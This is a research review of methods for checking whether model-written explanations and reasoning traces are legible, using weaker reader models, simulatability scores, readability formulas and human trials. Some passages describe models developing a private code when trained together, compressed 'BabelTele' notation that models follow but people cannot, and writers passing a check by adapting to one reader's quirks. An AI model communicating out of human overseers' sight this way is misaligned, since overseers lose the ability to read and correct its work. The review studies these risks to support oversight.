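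In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have the reader model write part of the solution instead of judging it. They count a partial solution as intelligible to a reader if the reader can take over and continue, at least for a few steps, without causing the solution to fail, a property they call *handoff robustness*. The method comes from an earlier experiment in chess, in which a strong program had to learn to play well with a weaker partner.

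The writer model was a version of Llama-2-7b specially trained on GSM8K, and it solved 39% of the test problems. The reader model was the ordinary chat version of Llama-2-7b, which is the same size but solved 24%.

The special training had also taught the writer a notation. GSM8K's sample answers repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, so "14 / 2 =" is followed by «14/2=7» and then the result. The reader does not use this notation when it works alone, so the notation is a kind of jargon. It was convenient to study because a program can count exactly how many answers contain it.

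The two models write each solution together. Both receive the problem, and a fair coin toss decides which of them writes each word, so control switches at unpredictable points and each model writes two words in a row on average. A program then compares the final number with the answer key. If they match, training makes the writer model more likely to produce that text; otherwise, the attempt is discarded. The reader model never changes. Each problem gets two attempts, and the second reverses every coin toss from the first, so that each model writes at the points where the other did before.

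If a writing habit confuses the smaller model, fewer joint solutions succeed and training reinforces the habit less. The reward therefore needs no explicit rule about notation, and the developer does not have to decide in advance what counts as jargon, which would be difficult for a model whose odd habits nobody had catalogued.

The share of the writer's answers that contained the brackets fell from 99% before the training to zero within 20 updates to the model. At that point the writer solved 33% of the problems by itself, down from 39% but still well above the reader's 24%. When West and colleagues trained the writer in the same way without the reader, 99% of its answers still contained the brackets, so practice at solving problems was not enough to remove them.

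Training without the reader also reduced accuracy, from 40% to 34%, so legibility doesn't seem to be the cause of the loss. West and colleagues suggest that discarding failed attempts leaves mostly easy problems to learn from. In a later version, the writer also learned to avoid failed solutions, and the reader's words counted for less in the training. The notation still disappeared, and accuracy stayed at around 40%. West and colleagues chose the settings for this version by how well the two models did together on a separate set of problems, without looking at the notation.

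### Adaptation or imitation

It is less clear that the writer learned what the reader could understand. In the main experiment, training reinforced every word of a successful solution, including the half the reader wrote, so the writer could have dropped the brackets by imitating a partner that didn't use them. Training the writer alone does not rule this out, because it then had no partner to imitate. The later version gave the reader's words a fifth of the normal weight, which weakens the imitation explanation but does not rule it out.

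In a second set of experiments, West and colleagues instructed the reader to work in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian while the writer began in English. The writer stopped using English entirely within 50 updates for German, French and Serbian, and within 80 for Bulgarian. The reader was the same model in every case, and it solved 24% of the problems in English but 12% in Serbian. The writer is therefore unlikely to have dropped English because the reader couldn't understand it.

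The writer had learned to produce text that its partner would continue successfully, and mixing languages apparently made that harder. When the two models started in different languages, neither of them English, their joint solutions often mixed languages at first, which seemed to confuse both models. The writer wrote in English for a time before adopting the reader's language.

How useful the text is to people therefore depends on the choice of reader. Pairing a writer with a Serbian-speaking reader produces text that helps Serbian speakers but is useless to most other people. The same could happen with less visible habits, such as the order of steps a small model prefers. West and colleagues suggest rotating several readers with different abilities and styles, which should make it harder for the writer to pass the test by adapting to one reader's quirks. They also warn that the two models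 might develop a private code if they train together, and recommend constraints to keep the text in human language.

### What counts as being followed

The experiments reward different behaviour in the reader, and each leaves a different way to succeed without following the text.

| Experiment | What the smaller or weaker model does | How it could succeed without following the text |
|---|---|---|
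| Kirchner and colleagues | Scores correct solutions above incorrect ones | By solving the problem itself, or by recognising the writer's style |
| Kim and Lee | Does the same with translated solutions | By solving the problem itself |
| West and colleagues | Writes randomly chosen words of a joint solution | By working from the question and ignoring much of what the writer added |

Judging a solution is similar to finding a planted error, while taking over from the writer is a form of continuing the work. A reader that can do one may not be able to do the other. It may continue a solution without detecting an earlier mistake, in which case the result will usually be wrong, or it may detect the mistake but be unable to finish the problem.

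All three measures are less informative when the reader can do the task without help. A reader that already gets 24% of the problems right will complete some joint solutions regardless of what the writer contributes, and a verifier that can add 42 and 126 does not need to see the sum. None of the experiments compares how readers do on a new problem with and without the explanation.

Only Kirchner and colleagues tested whether text that a small model can check is also easier for people. Their main trial supports a modest version of that claim for school arithmetic. West and colleagues used no human subjects, so their main evidence of intelligibility is that a notation disappeared. Removing unfamiliar notation would probably help most readers, but an answer without jargon can still omit an essential step.

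### Easy problems with known answers

These experiments are possible because arithmetic solutions are short and a program can check the final number. The results are hard to extend to other work, because a person who doubts a solution to a school problem can usually solve it again in a minute, but can't do that with a large software change or a new proof. The Llama experiments also used a 2023 model that solved fewer than six in ten of these problems even after training, so its explanations may have different problems from those of a model that solves them easily.

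The subject also has to be explainable in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how. Clearer writing cannot supply a step-by-step justification if the judgement doesn't have one.

Like the equilibrium theorem, all three methods require an answer key, which is their most serious limit. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also produce legible output in subjects without them, but they trained on only one dataset, so they could not test this.

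Without an answer key, a verifier would have to rely on signals such as whether several solutions agree or how convincing they sound. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the writer only for convincing the verifier, not for being right. The verifier still learned from the answer key between rounds, and became somewhat harder to fool. In the pilot, contractors' accuracy in judging the resulting solutions did not change significantly from one round to the next.

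## Measuring what a weaker model can do with a stronger model's text

A developer can also leave the writer model unchanged and measure how much better a weaker reader model does at a task with the writer's text than without it.

### An explanation as help for a student

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) illustrate the method with a university admissions committee. A future applicant can learn something about how the committee decides from past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also explains each past decision, the applicant should get better at predicting new ones, and the size of the improvement indicates how useful the explanations are.

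Let *T* be the teacher, here the committee, and *S* the student. The *simulation accuracy* *A* is the share of new cases in which *S* correctly predicts the decision of *T*. The value of the explanations is then:

value = *A*(student trained with explanations) − *A*(student trained without them)

The student sees explanations only during training. If it also saw them during the test, the teacher could use them to pass on its decisions in code, for example by highlighting the first word of a text for "no" and the second for "yes". The student could then predict every decision without knowing the reasons.

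One experiment used film reviews in which people had marked the phrases that showed the reviewer's opinion. A language model trained on 600 unmarked reviews classified 75.5% of new ones correctly. When the researchers also trained it to attend to the marked phrases, its accuracy rose to 81.5%, slightly higher than with 1,200 unmarked reviews. A second way of using the same marks gave 75.2%, no better than training without them. A low score can therefore result from how the model learns from an explanation rather than from a poor explanation.

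### Explanations that give the answer away

In a reader check before release, the reader model can see the text while it answers. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) allows this and corrects for its effects afterwards. An explanation *leaks* if the reader can name the writer's answer from the explanation alone. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. A model gave the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone can pick exhaustion from that explanation, though it gives hardly any reason for the answer.

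Leaking is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's own explanations leak about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. The correction is meant to stop leaked answers from hiding what the rest of an explanation does. The gain from an explanation is 1 if the reader predicts the answer only with it, −1 if the reader predicts the answer only without it, and 0 otherwise. *Leakage-adjusted simulatability*, or LAS, averages the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gives the two averages equal weight:

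LAS = ½ × (average gain when leaking + average gain when not leaking)

Suppose a writer explains ten answers, and eight of the explanations leak, meaning they give the answer away. Without explanations, the reader correctly predicts four of those eight answers and one of the other two. With them, it predicts all eight but neither of the other two. Its total rises from five to eight, but LAS is zero because the average gain is 0.5 for the leaking explanations and −0.5 for the rest, and LAS is the mean of the two. The whole improvement came from the leaking explanations, and the reader did worse with the others.

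Real results can differ just as much. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader predicted one system's answers 94% of the time using its explanations, yet the system's LAS was −15.8 points. A drawback of the equal weighting is that when nearly all explanations leak, the few that don't still determine half the score.

### Readers that already know the answer

Present-day language models know so much that they often need no explanation to predict another model's output. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifier was wrong about half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true label would score about 50%. Without examples or explanations, the language models scored above 70% on several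 datasets because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Explanations added little to this, and their content hardly seemed to matter. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only academic words, such as "professor", as evidence against the label. The reader's average score was 71.2% with either method.

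Replacing the labels with "Class 0" and "Class 1" prevents the reader from relying on general knowledge, but it also lets an explanation score well by leaking the label. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that only named the hidden class, for example "surgeon", and it beat every real method. Explanations helped most on labels that the readers found hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. A reader check will likewise be most informative when the reader model could not have worked out the text's content by itself.

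Researchers disagree about whether models' explanations of their own behaviour help readers predict that behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested helped a second model predict how the first would answer altered questions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from ordinary models helped none of the five readers. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak readers but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A text that improves a weak reader's score may therefore mislead a stronger one.

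### Growing portions of a trace

Roytburg and colleagues apply the method to *reasoning traces*, the working a model writes before its answer. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). They left out the leading commercial models because the makers of those models release only summaries of the reasoning.

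The readers were Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, and Phi-3-Mini, with about 4 billion. Each reader received the problem and the first three sentences of a trace, as if it had written them, and continued to an answer. It then started again with six sentences, then nine, until it had the whole trace. The reader took over the writer's work, as in tandem training, but neither model was trained on the result. Roytburg and colleagues scored only problems that all 12 models had solved, so a weak writer could not get a better score by solving just the easy ones. That also excluded the hardest problems, where a reader would need the most help.

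Let *μ*(*x*) be the share of right answers after the first *x* per cent of a writer's traces, averaged over traces and then over readers. *First-order transfer utility*, or FOTU, is the average of *μ* over all *n* portions:

FOTU = (1/*n*) × [*μ*(*x*₁) + *μ*(*x*₂) + … + *μ*(*x*ₙ)]

The study used 50 portions, from 2% to 100%. An invented five-sentence trace is enough to show the calculation. A taxi charges £4 plus £2 a mile, and the question is how many miles an £18 trip covered.

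| Sentence added | Larger reader | Smaller reader | *μ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fare has a fixed part and a part for distance. | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Without the fixed £4, £14 is left. | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| But perhaps the £4 includes the first mile. | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| No, every mile costs extra, so divide 14 by 2. | right | right | 1 |
| The trip was 7 miles. | right | right | 1 |

FOTU is (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.5. The larger reader's answer changed from right to wrong after the third sentence. That counts towards a separate *regression rate*, the share of additions that cause such a change.

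A trace that opened with "The trip was 7 miles" would score a perfect 1 if the readers copied the number. To catch this, Roytburg and colleagues also measure how widely the readers' first right answers are spread along the traces. But a trace would also score 1 if both readers could solve the problem alone, because the average doesn't account for how they do without a trace. This matters little for ranking writers on the same problems, but it means that a FOTU of 35% is not a gain of 35 points over what the readers score alone.

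### Accuracy, length and transfer

The most accurate model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, came tenth of 12 on transfer. Kimi-K2, the third most accurate, came first.

| Writer model | Mean accuracy | Transfer rank | FOTU on mathematics | Mean trace length on mathematics (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 10 | 34.7% | 581 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70% | 1 | 60.0% | 2,164 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 54.9% | 3,456 |
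| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 34.2% | 684 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 57.7% | 4,471 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation (−0.35) between accuracy and transfer across all 36 combinations of model and dataset. Part of this comes from differences between the datasets, because most of the models had high accuracy and low transfer on mathematics but lower accuracy and higher transfer on science. Within each dataset, the paper's scores give a correlation of −0.25 for mathematics, −0.13 for science and −0.06 for the law-school questions. With only 12 models, none of these differs reliably from zero. The study therefore gives little reason to think that better reasoners generally write less useful traces, even if GPT-OSS-120B does.

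The link with length is much stronger. The paper reports a correlation of +0.68 between length and transfer, and within the datasets it is 0.82 for mathematics, 0.83 for science and 0.69 for the law-school questions.

Longer traces may help because they include steps that shorter ones skip, which is what the measure is meant to detect. But the portions are percentages of each trace's length, so the first fifth of an average OpenReasoning-32B trace on mathematics is about 900 tokens, which is longer than an entire average trace from GPT-OSS-120B. A long trace may also contain the answer by the halfway point, followed only by checks, in which case the reader can copy the answer in half of the portions.

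As a check, Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of the transfer score that length predicts. The remainder still had a correlation of +0.73 with the original score, which they take as a sign that transfer captures more than length. This is weak evidence, because if length has an ordinary correlation of *r* with the score, the remainder always has a correlation of √(1 − *r*²) with the score. For *r* = 0.68 that is 0.73, so the result would have been the same if the remainder were pure noise.

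The rankings changed little between the two readers, or when the team added a third with 7 billion parameters. But trace length also ranks the models consistently from one dataset to the next, so stable rankings don't show what the score measures. A better test would give every reader the same number of tokens and delete any statement of the answer.

### Copying the answer or continuing the reasoning

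In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the study. They cut traces from three stronger models into ten progressively longer portions and gave them to four weaker models. In one version the weaker model had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning first.

With complete traces, the readers came within 0.17 percentage points of the writers' accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, although the weakest reader solved only 16% of the problems by itself. Much of this was copying. When the readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first right answers came only after the trace had stated the answer, but 88% came before that point when they could continue reasoning. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 portions of the traces that helped before the answer appeared. About half gave a way to approach the problem,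 and nearly all the others gave intermediate results.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a partial trace can help the model that reads it. The paper defines the *potential* of a partial trace as the probability that a model will reach the right answer from there, and measures it by having the model finish the trace many times. Given the first 20% of a stronger model's trace, weaker models could solve competition problems they had previously failed.

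It is unclear how far this applies to Roytburg and colleagues' two readers. Both could continue reasoning, but neither had been specially trained to do so, and a program forced an answer when they failed to produce one. Transfer tended to be lower when the answer appeared later in the trace, as we would expect if the readers were copying it, but the correlations were only −0.12 to −0.27.

A reader check should remove the conclusion from the text before testing whether the reader can follow the argument. Even then, the reader has only solved the same problem with help. Pruthi and colleagues took explanations away and then tested the reader on new problems, but none of these trace studies does the same with traces.

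### Missing steps and false facts

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces with high transfer are easier to check by asking small models whether a trace was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces came from problems that most of the writers had failed, and in others the researchers had inserted wrong answers. The main result concerns *precision*, the share of rejected traces that are wrong.

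On mathematics, the correlation between a writer's transfer score and Phi-3-Mini's precision was +0.90 for inserted errors and +0.87 for natural ones. Phi-3-Mini rejected 73% of Kimi-K2's naturally wrong traces but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. After the researchers controlled for length, the correlation was still +0.84 for inserted errors but fell to +0.48 for natural ones, which could be chance with only 11 writers. For the other two checkers, the natural-error figures were +0.16 and +0.03. Length may therefore explain most of the link between transfer score and precision for natural errors.

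On graduate science, no link between transfer and checking remained after adjusting for length. The correlation between transfer and Phi-3-Mini's precision on inserted errors fell from +0.77 to −0.09 with the adjustment. Kimi-K2's science traces were among the most helpful to small readers, yet Phi-3-Mini rejected only 14% of those with inserted errors and none of the naturally wrong ones.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. Suppose a text says that thunder came three seconds after the lightning, so the storm was 1,020 metres away. A reader that doesn't know the speed of sound cannot reproduce the calculation, and its failure reveals a missing step. If the text adds that sound travels at 340 metres a second, the reader can multiply and get the same distance. But if the text gives the speed as 430 metres a second, the reader can get 1,290 metres in the same way. A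 reader that doesn't know the true speed cannot detect the error from the text.

A small reader can therefore detect a missing step, but it cannot check facts it has not learned. A larger reader would have learned more facts, but it might also fill in missing steps without anyone noticing. Giving a small reader reliable reference works might avoid that trade-off, but none of these studies tested this.

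A clear trace can also lead different models to the same wrong answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, passed traces between five models after removing explicit answers. On medical calculations, shared traces raised the models' agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of that agreement was on wrong answers. Accuracy changed much less. The models averaged 29% with no reasoning and between 23% and 39% with another model's trace, depending on which model wrote it. The weakest model's traces cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 45% to 24%.

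Transfer utility cannot measure this harm because it uses only traces that end in the right answer. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes *guidability*, how well a model builds on helpful steps from another model, from *recoverability*, how well it returns to correct reasoning after misleading ones. The reader in a check needs both, since a reader that follows everything it receives will accept a well-written mistake.

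### What training rewards, and who reads

Developers often train language models with *reward models*, which score outputs. Roytburg and colleagues compared the scores of three reward models with transfer on 1,761 problems that every writer had solved. The correlations were between −0.09 and −0.05, so training a writer on such scores would not particularly favour traces that a weak reader can use.

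Nobody has shown that people would benefit from such a push either. Roytburg and colleagues used no human readers and acknowledge that legibility for people may differ. One of Bachmann and colleagues' examples is a maths problem that gives a woman's total times for a nine-kilometre walk at two speeds, including a stop at a coffee shop. A small model readily set up the equations and found her speed, which most people would consider the hard part. It then often failed to substitute that speed back into an equation and find how long she spent in the shop. A sentence that supplied this step would sharply raise the model's score but tell most people very little.

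## Whether a model's understanding predicts a person's

A model that takes a reading test in a person's place may understand a text that people can't, in which case the test misses the problem. The model may also have trouble where people wouldn't, as the small model did with the time spent in the coffee shop, and the test then raises a false alarm.

### Text for models only

The clearest example of a model's understanding failing to predict a person's comes from *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*. Jiayi Zhu and colleagues told a language model to compress documents for "another equally intelligent LLM" rather than a human. The model could take each word from whichever language expressed the idea most briefly and replace conjunctions and long sentences with symbols or emoji, but it had to keep every detail. The models received no special training and no codebook.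 The researchers call the notation BabelTele.

One of the documents was a Chinese appeal judgment about a flat whose buyer had waited years for the ownership certificate. In BabelTele, the buyer is π, the defendants are Δ, and Chinese legal terms alternate with English abbreviations and arrows. "Main cert done, indiv=⊘" apparently means the building had its certificate but the buyer's flat did not.

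Zhu and colleagues tested what survived the compression by having models answer multiple-choice questions about the documents. They define *semantic fidelity* as a model's accuracy with the compressed text, as a percentage of its accuracy with the original. Their main result is 99.5% fidelity at 27.9% of the original length. The same 99.5% appears in a test of 214 questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, in which Anthropic's Claude read passages compressed by either Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude's accuracy was 94.9% with the originals and 94.4% with the compressed versions, a difference of one question.

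That was the best result in the test. Other pairs of models lost much more:

| Model answering | Original passages | Compressed by GPT-5.4 | Compressed by Qwen | Compressed by Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94.9% | 94.4% | 80.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini | 97.2% | 93.5% | 85.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 92.5% | 75.7% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek | 94.4% | 90.2% | 79.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen | 94.4% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 70.1% |
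| Kimi | 93.0% | 89.3% | 72.0% | 68.7% |

Fidelity depended more on which model wrote the text than on which model read it. Across the six writers tested, changing the reader moved accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points, while changing the writer moved it by 16 to 22. Kimi did worst of all with passages it had compressed itself, so BabelTele does not seem to be a private code that its writer reads best. Some of the difference between writers is probably due to the length of their compressed texts. On another dataset, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini 3.1 Pro more than 95%.

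Using a smaller model as the reader would not reliably have screened out the notation. Five Qwen models of different sizes lost 11 to 15 points when they read passages that Gemini had compressed, and the larger models had no consistent advantage. The smallest, with 14 billion parameters, still answered 64% of the questions correctly, against 25% for blind guessing.

Zhu and colleagues also gave ten passages, with three questions each, to paid university students and to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The students answered fewer questions correctly with BabelTele than with the originals and found it harder, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. The human evidence is thin because the test had thirty questions and the paper doesn't state how many students took part. Gemini had also written the BabelTele versions that it read. The students saw either an original or a BabelTele version, not an ordinary summary,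 so the test can't separate the effect of the notation from that of shortening.

A small trial is enough to convince most people that students struggle with a page of π, Δ and mixed Chinese and English. A larger one would mainly give a better estimate of how much understanding they lose. The more important finding for a reader check is that a model can still answer the questions, so a check based on them would pass this text and send it to a person who can't use it.

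### How unexpected a text is

A check based on *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, would have stopped BabelTele. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones. For Llama-3-8B, the original passages had an average perplexity of 9.6, ordinary summaries 11.3 and BabelTele 176.6. Across eight models, BabelTele's perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the originals, so almost any threshold would flag it.

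But unusual text is not always hard to follow. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, note that text simplified to a restricted vocabulary can have a higher perplexity than advanced academic prose, because models were trained on little writing like it. A perplexity check could therefore wrongly flag text written for the weakest readers. It can also miss unclear text, since Černý and colleagues found predictable passages that people could not understand. The message about the slim scan is a short English sentence made of common words, and a threshold set to catch emoji and mixed languages might well miss it.

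For single words, the equivalent measure is *surprisal*, which is higher the less probable a word is in its context. Surprisal is related to how people read. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, as they read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, some in the original and some in a version simplified by language teachers. Simplification reduced the time spent on each word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 for the others.

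The researchers then tested how well 20 scoring methods predicted where simplification would make reading easier. These included traditional formulas, commercial systems used in schools and ratings by leading language models. All were poor predictors compared with simple word properties such as length, frequency and especially surprisal. This held for native and second-language readers, and for passages and single sentences.

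People can read a phrase quickly without understanding it, though. An engineer could read "slim scan" without pausing and still not know what it meant. Surprisal may help find sentences that slow people down, but a reader check also has to find the ones that people read smoothly and misunderstand.

### Ratings by formulas and models

The most common automatic measure of readability is much cruder. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

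grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang" has eight words and ten syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 2.3. By this measure, a child of seven or eight could read it.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was only 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.37 for the best formula. People gave one summary, about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, an average of 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. Its long medical words made it score as harder to read, and the formulas did not account for its explanation that the syndrome is "a very serious lung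 disease".

Five language models did better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56. Even the highest correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. That correlation may also be slightly too high, because Cachola and colleagues tried three prompts and reported the one that worked best on the same 60 summaries.

Models don't always beat readability formulas. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) tested ten openly available models on 14 datasets in six languages. When they only asked for a rating, as earlier researchers had done, the models beat the best formula on only six datasets. Results improved when the prompt used the human raters' scale, with a definition of each level where one existed, and when the score was an average over the ratings the model might give. Combining a model's rating with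 a formula then beat the formulas alone on all 14 datasets.

Thieffry and Martinc found further gains from letting a model reason before rating and from showing it one sample text per level. Removing the definitions of the levels reduced one small model's average correlation with the correct levels from 0.60 to 0.47. A developer who asks a reader model for a clarity rating should at least define the scale and supply examples. But most of these studies only compare a model's rating of a text with a person's rating or a publisher's label, and ratings are the weakest test of understanding.

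### Readers with different knowledge

An average rating also hides differences between readers. Cachola and colleagues took their human ratings from *Know Your Audience* (2024). In that study, August, Lo and colleagues gave people summaries of the same research at different levels of complexity. In one experiment, readers who knew least about the topic found the simplest summaries much easier to read and understand than the most complex ones. Readers who knew the topic at least moderately well showed no clear difference. Checking text with a reader model that represents the general public could therefore lead to explanations that don't help an expert.

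The difficulty of individual words also varies between readers. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) used eye-tracking data from 1,001 people reading English as a second language. It calculated surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word is in context, at each of a language model's successive layers. The layers that best predicted how long people first looked at a word tended to be deeper for readers with small vocabularies than for those with large ones. The difference was small, and surprisal only modestly improved predictions for new texts, but no single surprisal score seems to fit every reader.

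Models could in principle adapt if someone told them who the reader was. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-WHY* by asking GPT-4 to answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. GPT-4 wrote three explanations for each question, one each for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school.

In the first study, three people judged which of the three levels each explanation suited, without knowing the intended level, and the majority decided. Across 400 questions, GPT-4's explanations matched the intended level about half the time, compared with a third for random choice. Most of the model's explanations seemed to suit high-school readers. The researchers also searched the web for explanations at each level for 40 questions, and 79% of those matched.

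The second study recruited adults at each level of education, including separate groups with graduate degrees in physics and psychology. An explanation counted as informative if readers said it introduced something new and they could connect it with what they already knew. Each of 40 questions went to five people in each group. On average, the explanations from the web were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. For physics graduates, GPT-4's graduate-level explanation was informative only 19% of the time, even though the researchers had selected explanations that people in the first study had judged right for that level.

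This evidence comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may do better. The people in the second study also reported for themselves what they had learned, and were not tested on it. But the study shows that an explanation can fail readers in two ways. It can tell them nothing new, or it can introduce ideas that they cannot connect to anything. A reader model that only answers questions about the text would detect neither failure, because its knowledge differs from the reader's.

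### Models that pretend to know less

To make a reader model better at predicting what a person would understand, a developer might tell it to behave like a less knowledgeable person. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this idea using 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, aged about 8 to 11, to 750 questions on 156 texts. They told six language models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the student "may not always answer correctly".

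The comparison pupils got 69% of the questions right, and the models got between 96% and 99%. More capable models tended to resemble the pupils less. The models' results were a poor guide to which questions the pupils would find hard. Their success on each question had a correlation of between 0.24 and 0.33 with the comparison pupils' success, whereas a separate group of pupils had a correlation of 0.90. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because questions that are easy to guess, such as true-or-false ones, were also easier for the pupils.

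Balog and Bakken then restricted the model's memory. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down at most four facts and lost access to the text before it saw the question. This brought the average score of one small model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, to within about three points of the pupils', but its correlation with them on individual questions rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. In another version, the model saw the question first and noted two relevant facts. The correlation rose to 0.45, but the model's average score was still 24 points above the pupils'.

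A simulated reader can thus fail about as often as real pupils but on different questions. That would be a serious defect in a reader check. A developer might learn from the failure rate that a text is too hard for its audience, but the failed questions would direct the writer model to the wrong passages.

Models also reason too neatly when they imitate beginners. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares what learners say while working on a problem with what models write when asked to continue as novices. The models' text was more coherent, wordier and more focused on the solution than the learners' speech, which was hesitant and fragmented. The paper likens this to the expert blind spot, experts' difficulty in seeing what confuses a beginner.

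Some evidence points in the other direction. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models that have had only the first stage of training reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. The paper proposes adding a supervisor model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know each fact, and lets the simulated person use the fact with that probability. This might make the errors more realistic, but only if the supervisor's estimates are accurate.

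Developers could also ask the model to predict a person's answer instead of imitating the person. One prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) instructs the model to consider first whether an average pupil in a given grade would answer correctly and, if not, to give the wrong answer that such a pupil would most likely choose. This at least lets the model use its knowledge of pupils without having to suppress its knowledge of the subject.

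### Comprehension and confidence in Google's trial

The strongest evidence that a model's judgement of clarity can help people comes from Google. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one Gemini model simplified texts, a second rated their readability from 1 to 10 and a third checked for lost or distorted information. Over 824 rounds, another model used these scores to improve the first model's instructions. Google's developers had tuned the readability rater against human judgements. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) reports that the rater agreed with people better than Flesch-Kincaid did.

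The researchers then tested the simplified texts on 4,563 adults, using 31 excerpts from medical papers, biology articles, legal documents, financial writing, literature and philosophy, and technology news. Each participant read about one subject, and the researchers excluded people with a background in it. They randomly assigned whether participants saw the original, the simplified version or both, and whether participants could look back at the text while answering. Each excerpt had two questions with five options each, and participants rated their confidence after each answer.

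Among participants who could look back at the text, those given the simplified version answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those given the original, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was largest for medical papers (14.6 points) and much smaller for finance (5.5), technology (3.8) and law (3.5). Accuracy fell by up to nine points when people couldn't look back, but the advantage of the simplified texts stayed about the same.

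The largest gain on a single question was 38 points, for a passage about a disease that combines emphysema with pulmonary fibrosis. The simplified version explained both terms and split up a dense sentence. Results for some other questions got worse, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to chance or to a distortion the system had introduced.

Confidence rose by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2, but it did not always rise with comprehension. It increased significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, where the paper claims no significant gain in accuracy. For technology, the paper reports a gain in accuracy but only an upward trend in confidence. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. A system that collected only users' opinions would have overestimated the benefit in some subjects and underestimated it in others.

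The trial supports the claim that people understand somewhat more on average when developers tune a model's readability ratings against human judgements and use them to guide rewriting. It does not show that the ratings can identify which texts people will fail to understand. Even with the simplified versions, participants got fewer than half the questions right. The researchers didn't give the same questions to a reader model, so the trial can't show whether a model's failures would have predicted the participants' failures. Paid participants with no particular interest in the material may also have hurried, which would have lowered scores in every group.

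### False alarms and untested readers

There is much less research on models having trouble with texts that people would understand. Guidroz and colleagues warn that their system may struggle with new terms and recent slang, because it relies on what the model learned in training. Grossman and Chen suggest that models may have trouble rating children's stories and very short texts that lack context. None of these studies reports how often a model would reject a text that its intended readers could follow.

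Repeated false alarms use extra computation and can also make the message worse. If a reader model keeps flagging terms the user knows, the writer model will define them, and the message will become longer without becoming clearer. The user may then miss the one sentence that needed attention.

The texts in these studies are mostly school passages, news articles, encyclopedia entries, scientific summaries, short extracts from contracts or tax guidance, and answers to general questions. The readers are mostly schoolchildren, students, language learners and paid online participants. The contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each arithmetic solution are more like the people who would check a model's work, but they were not relying on the answers for their own projects.

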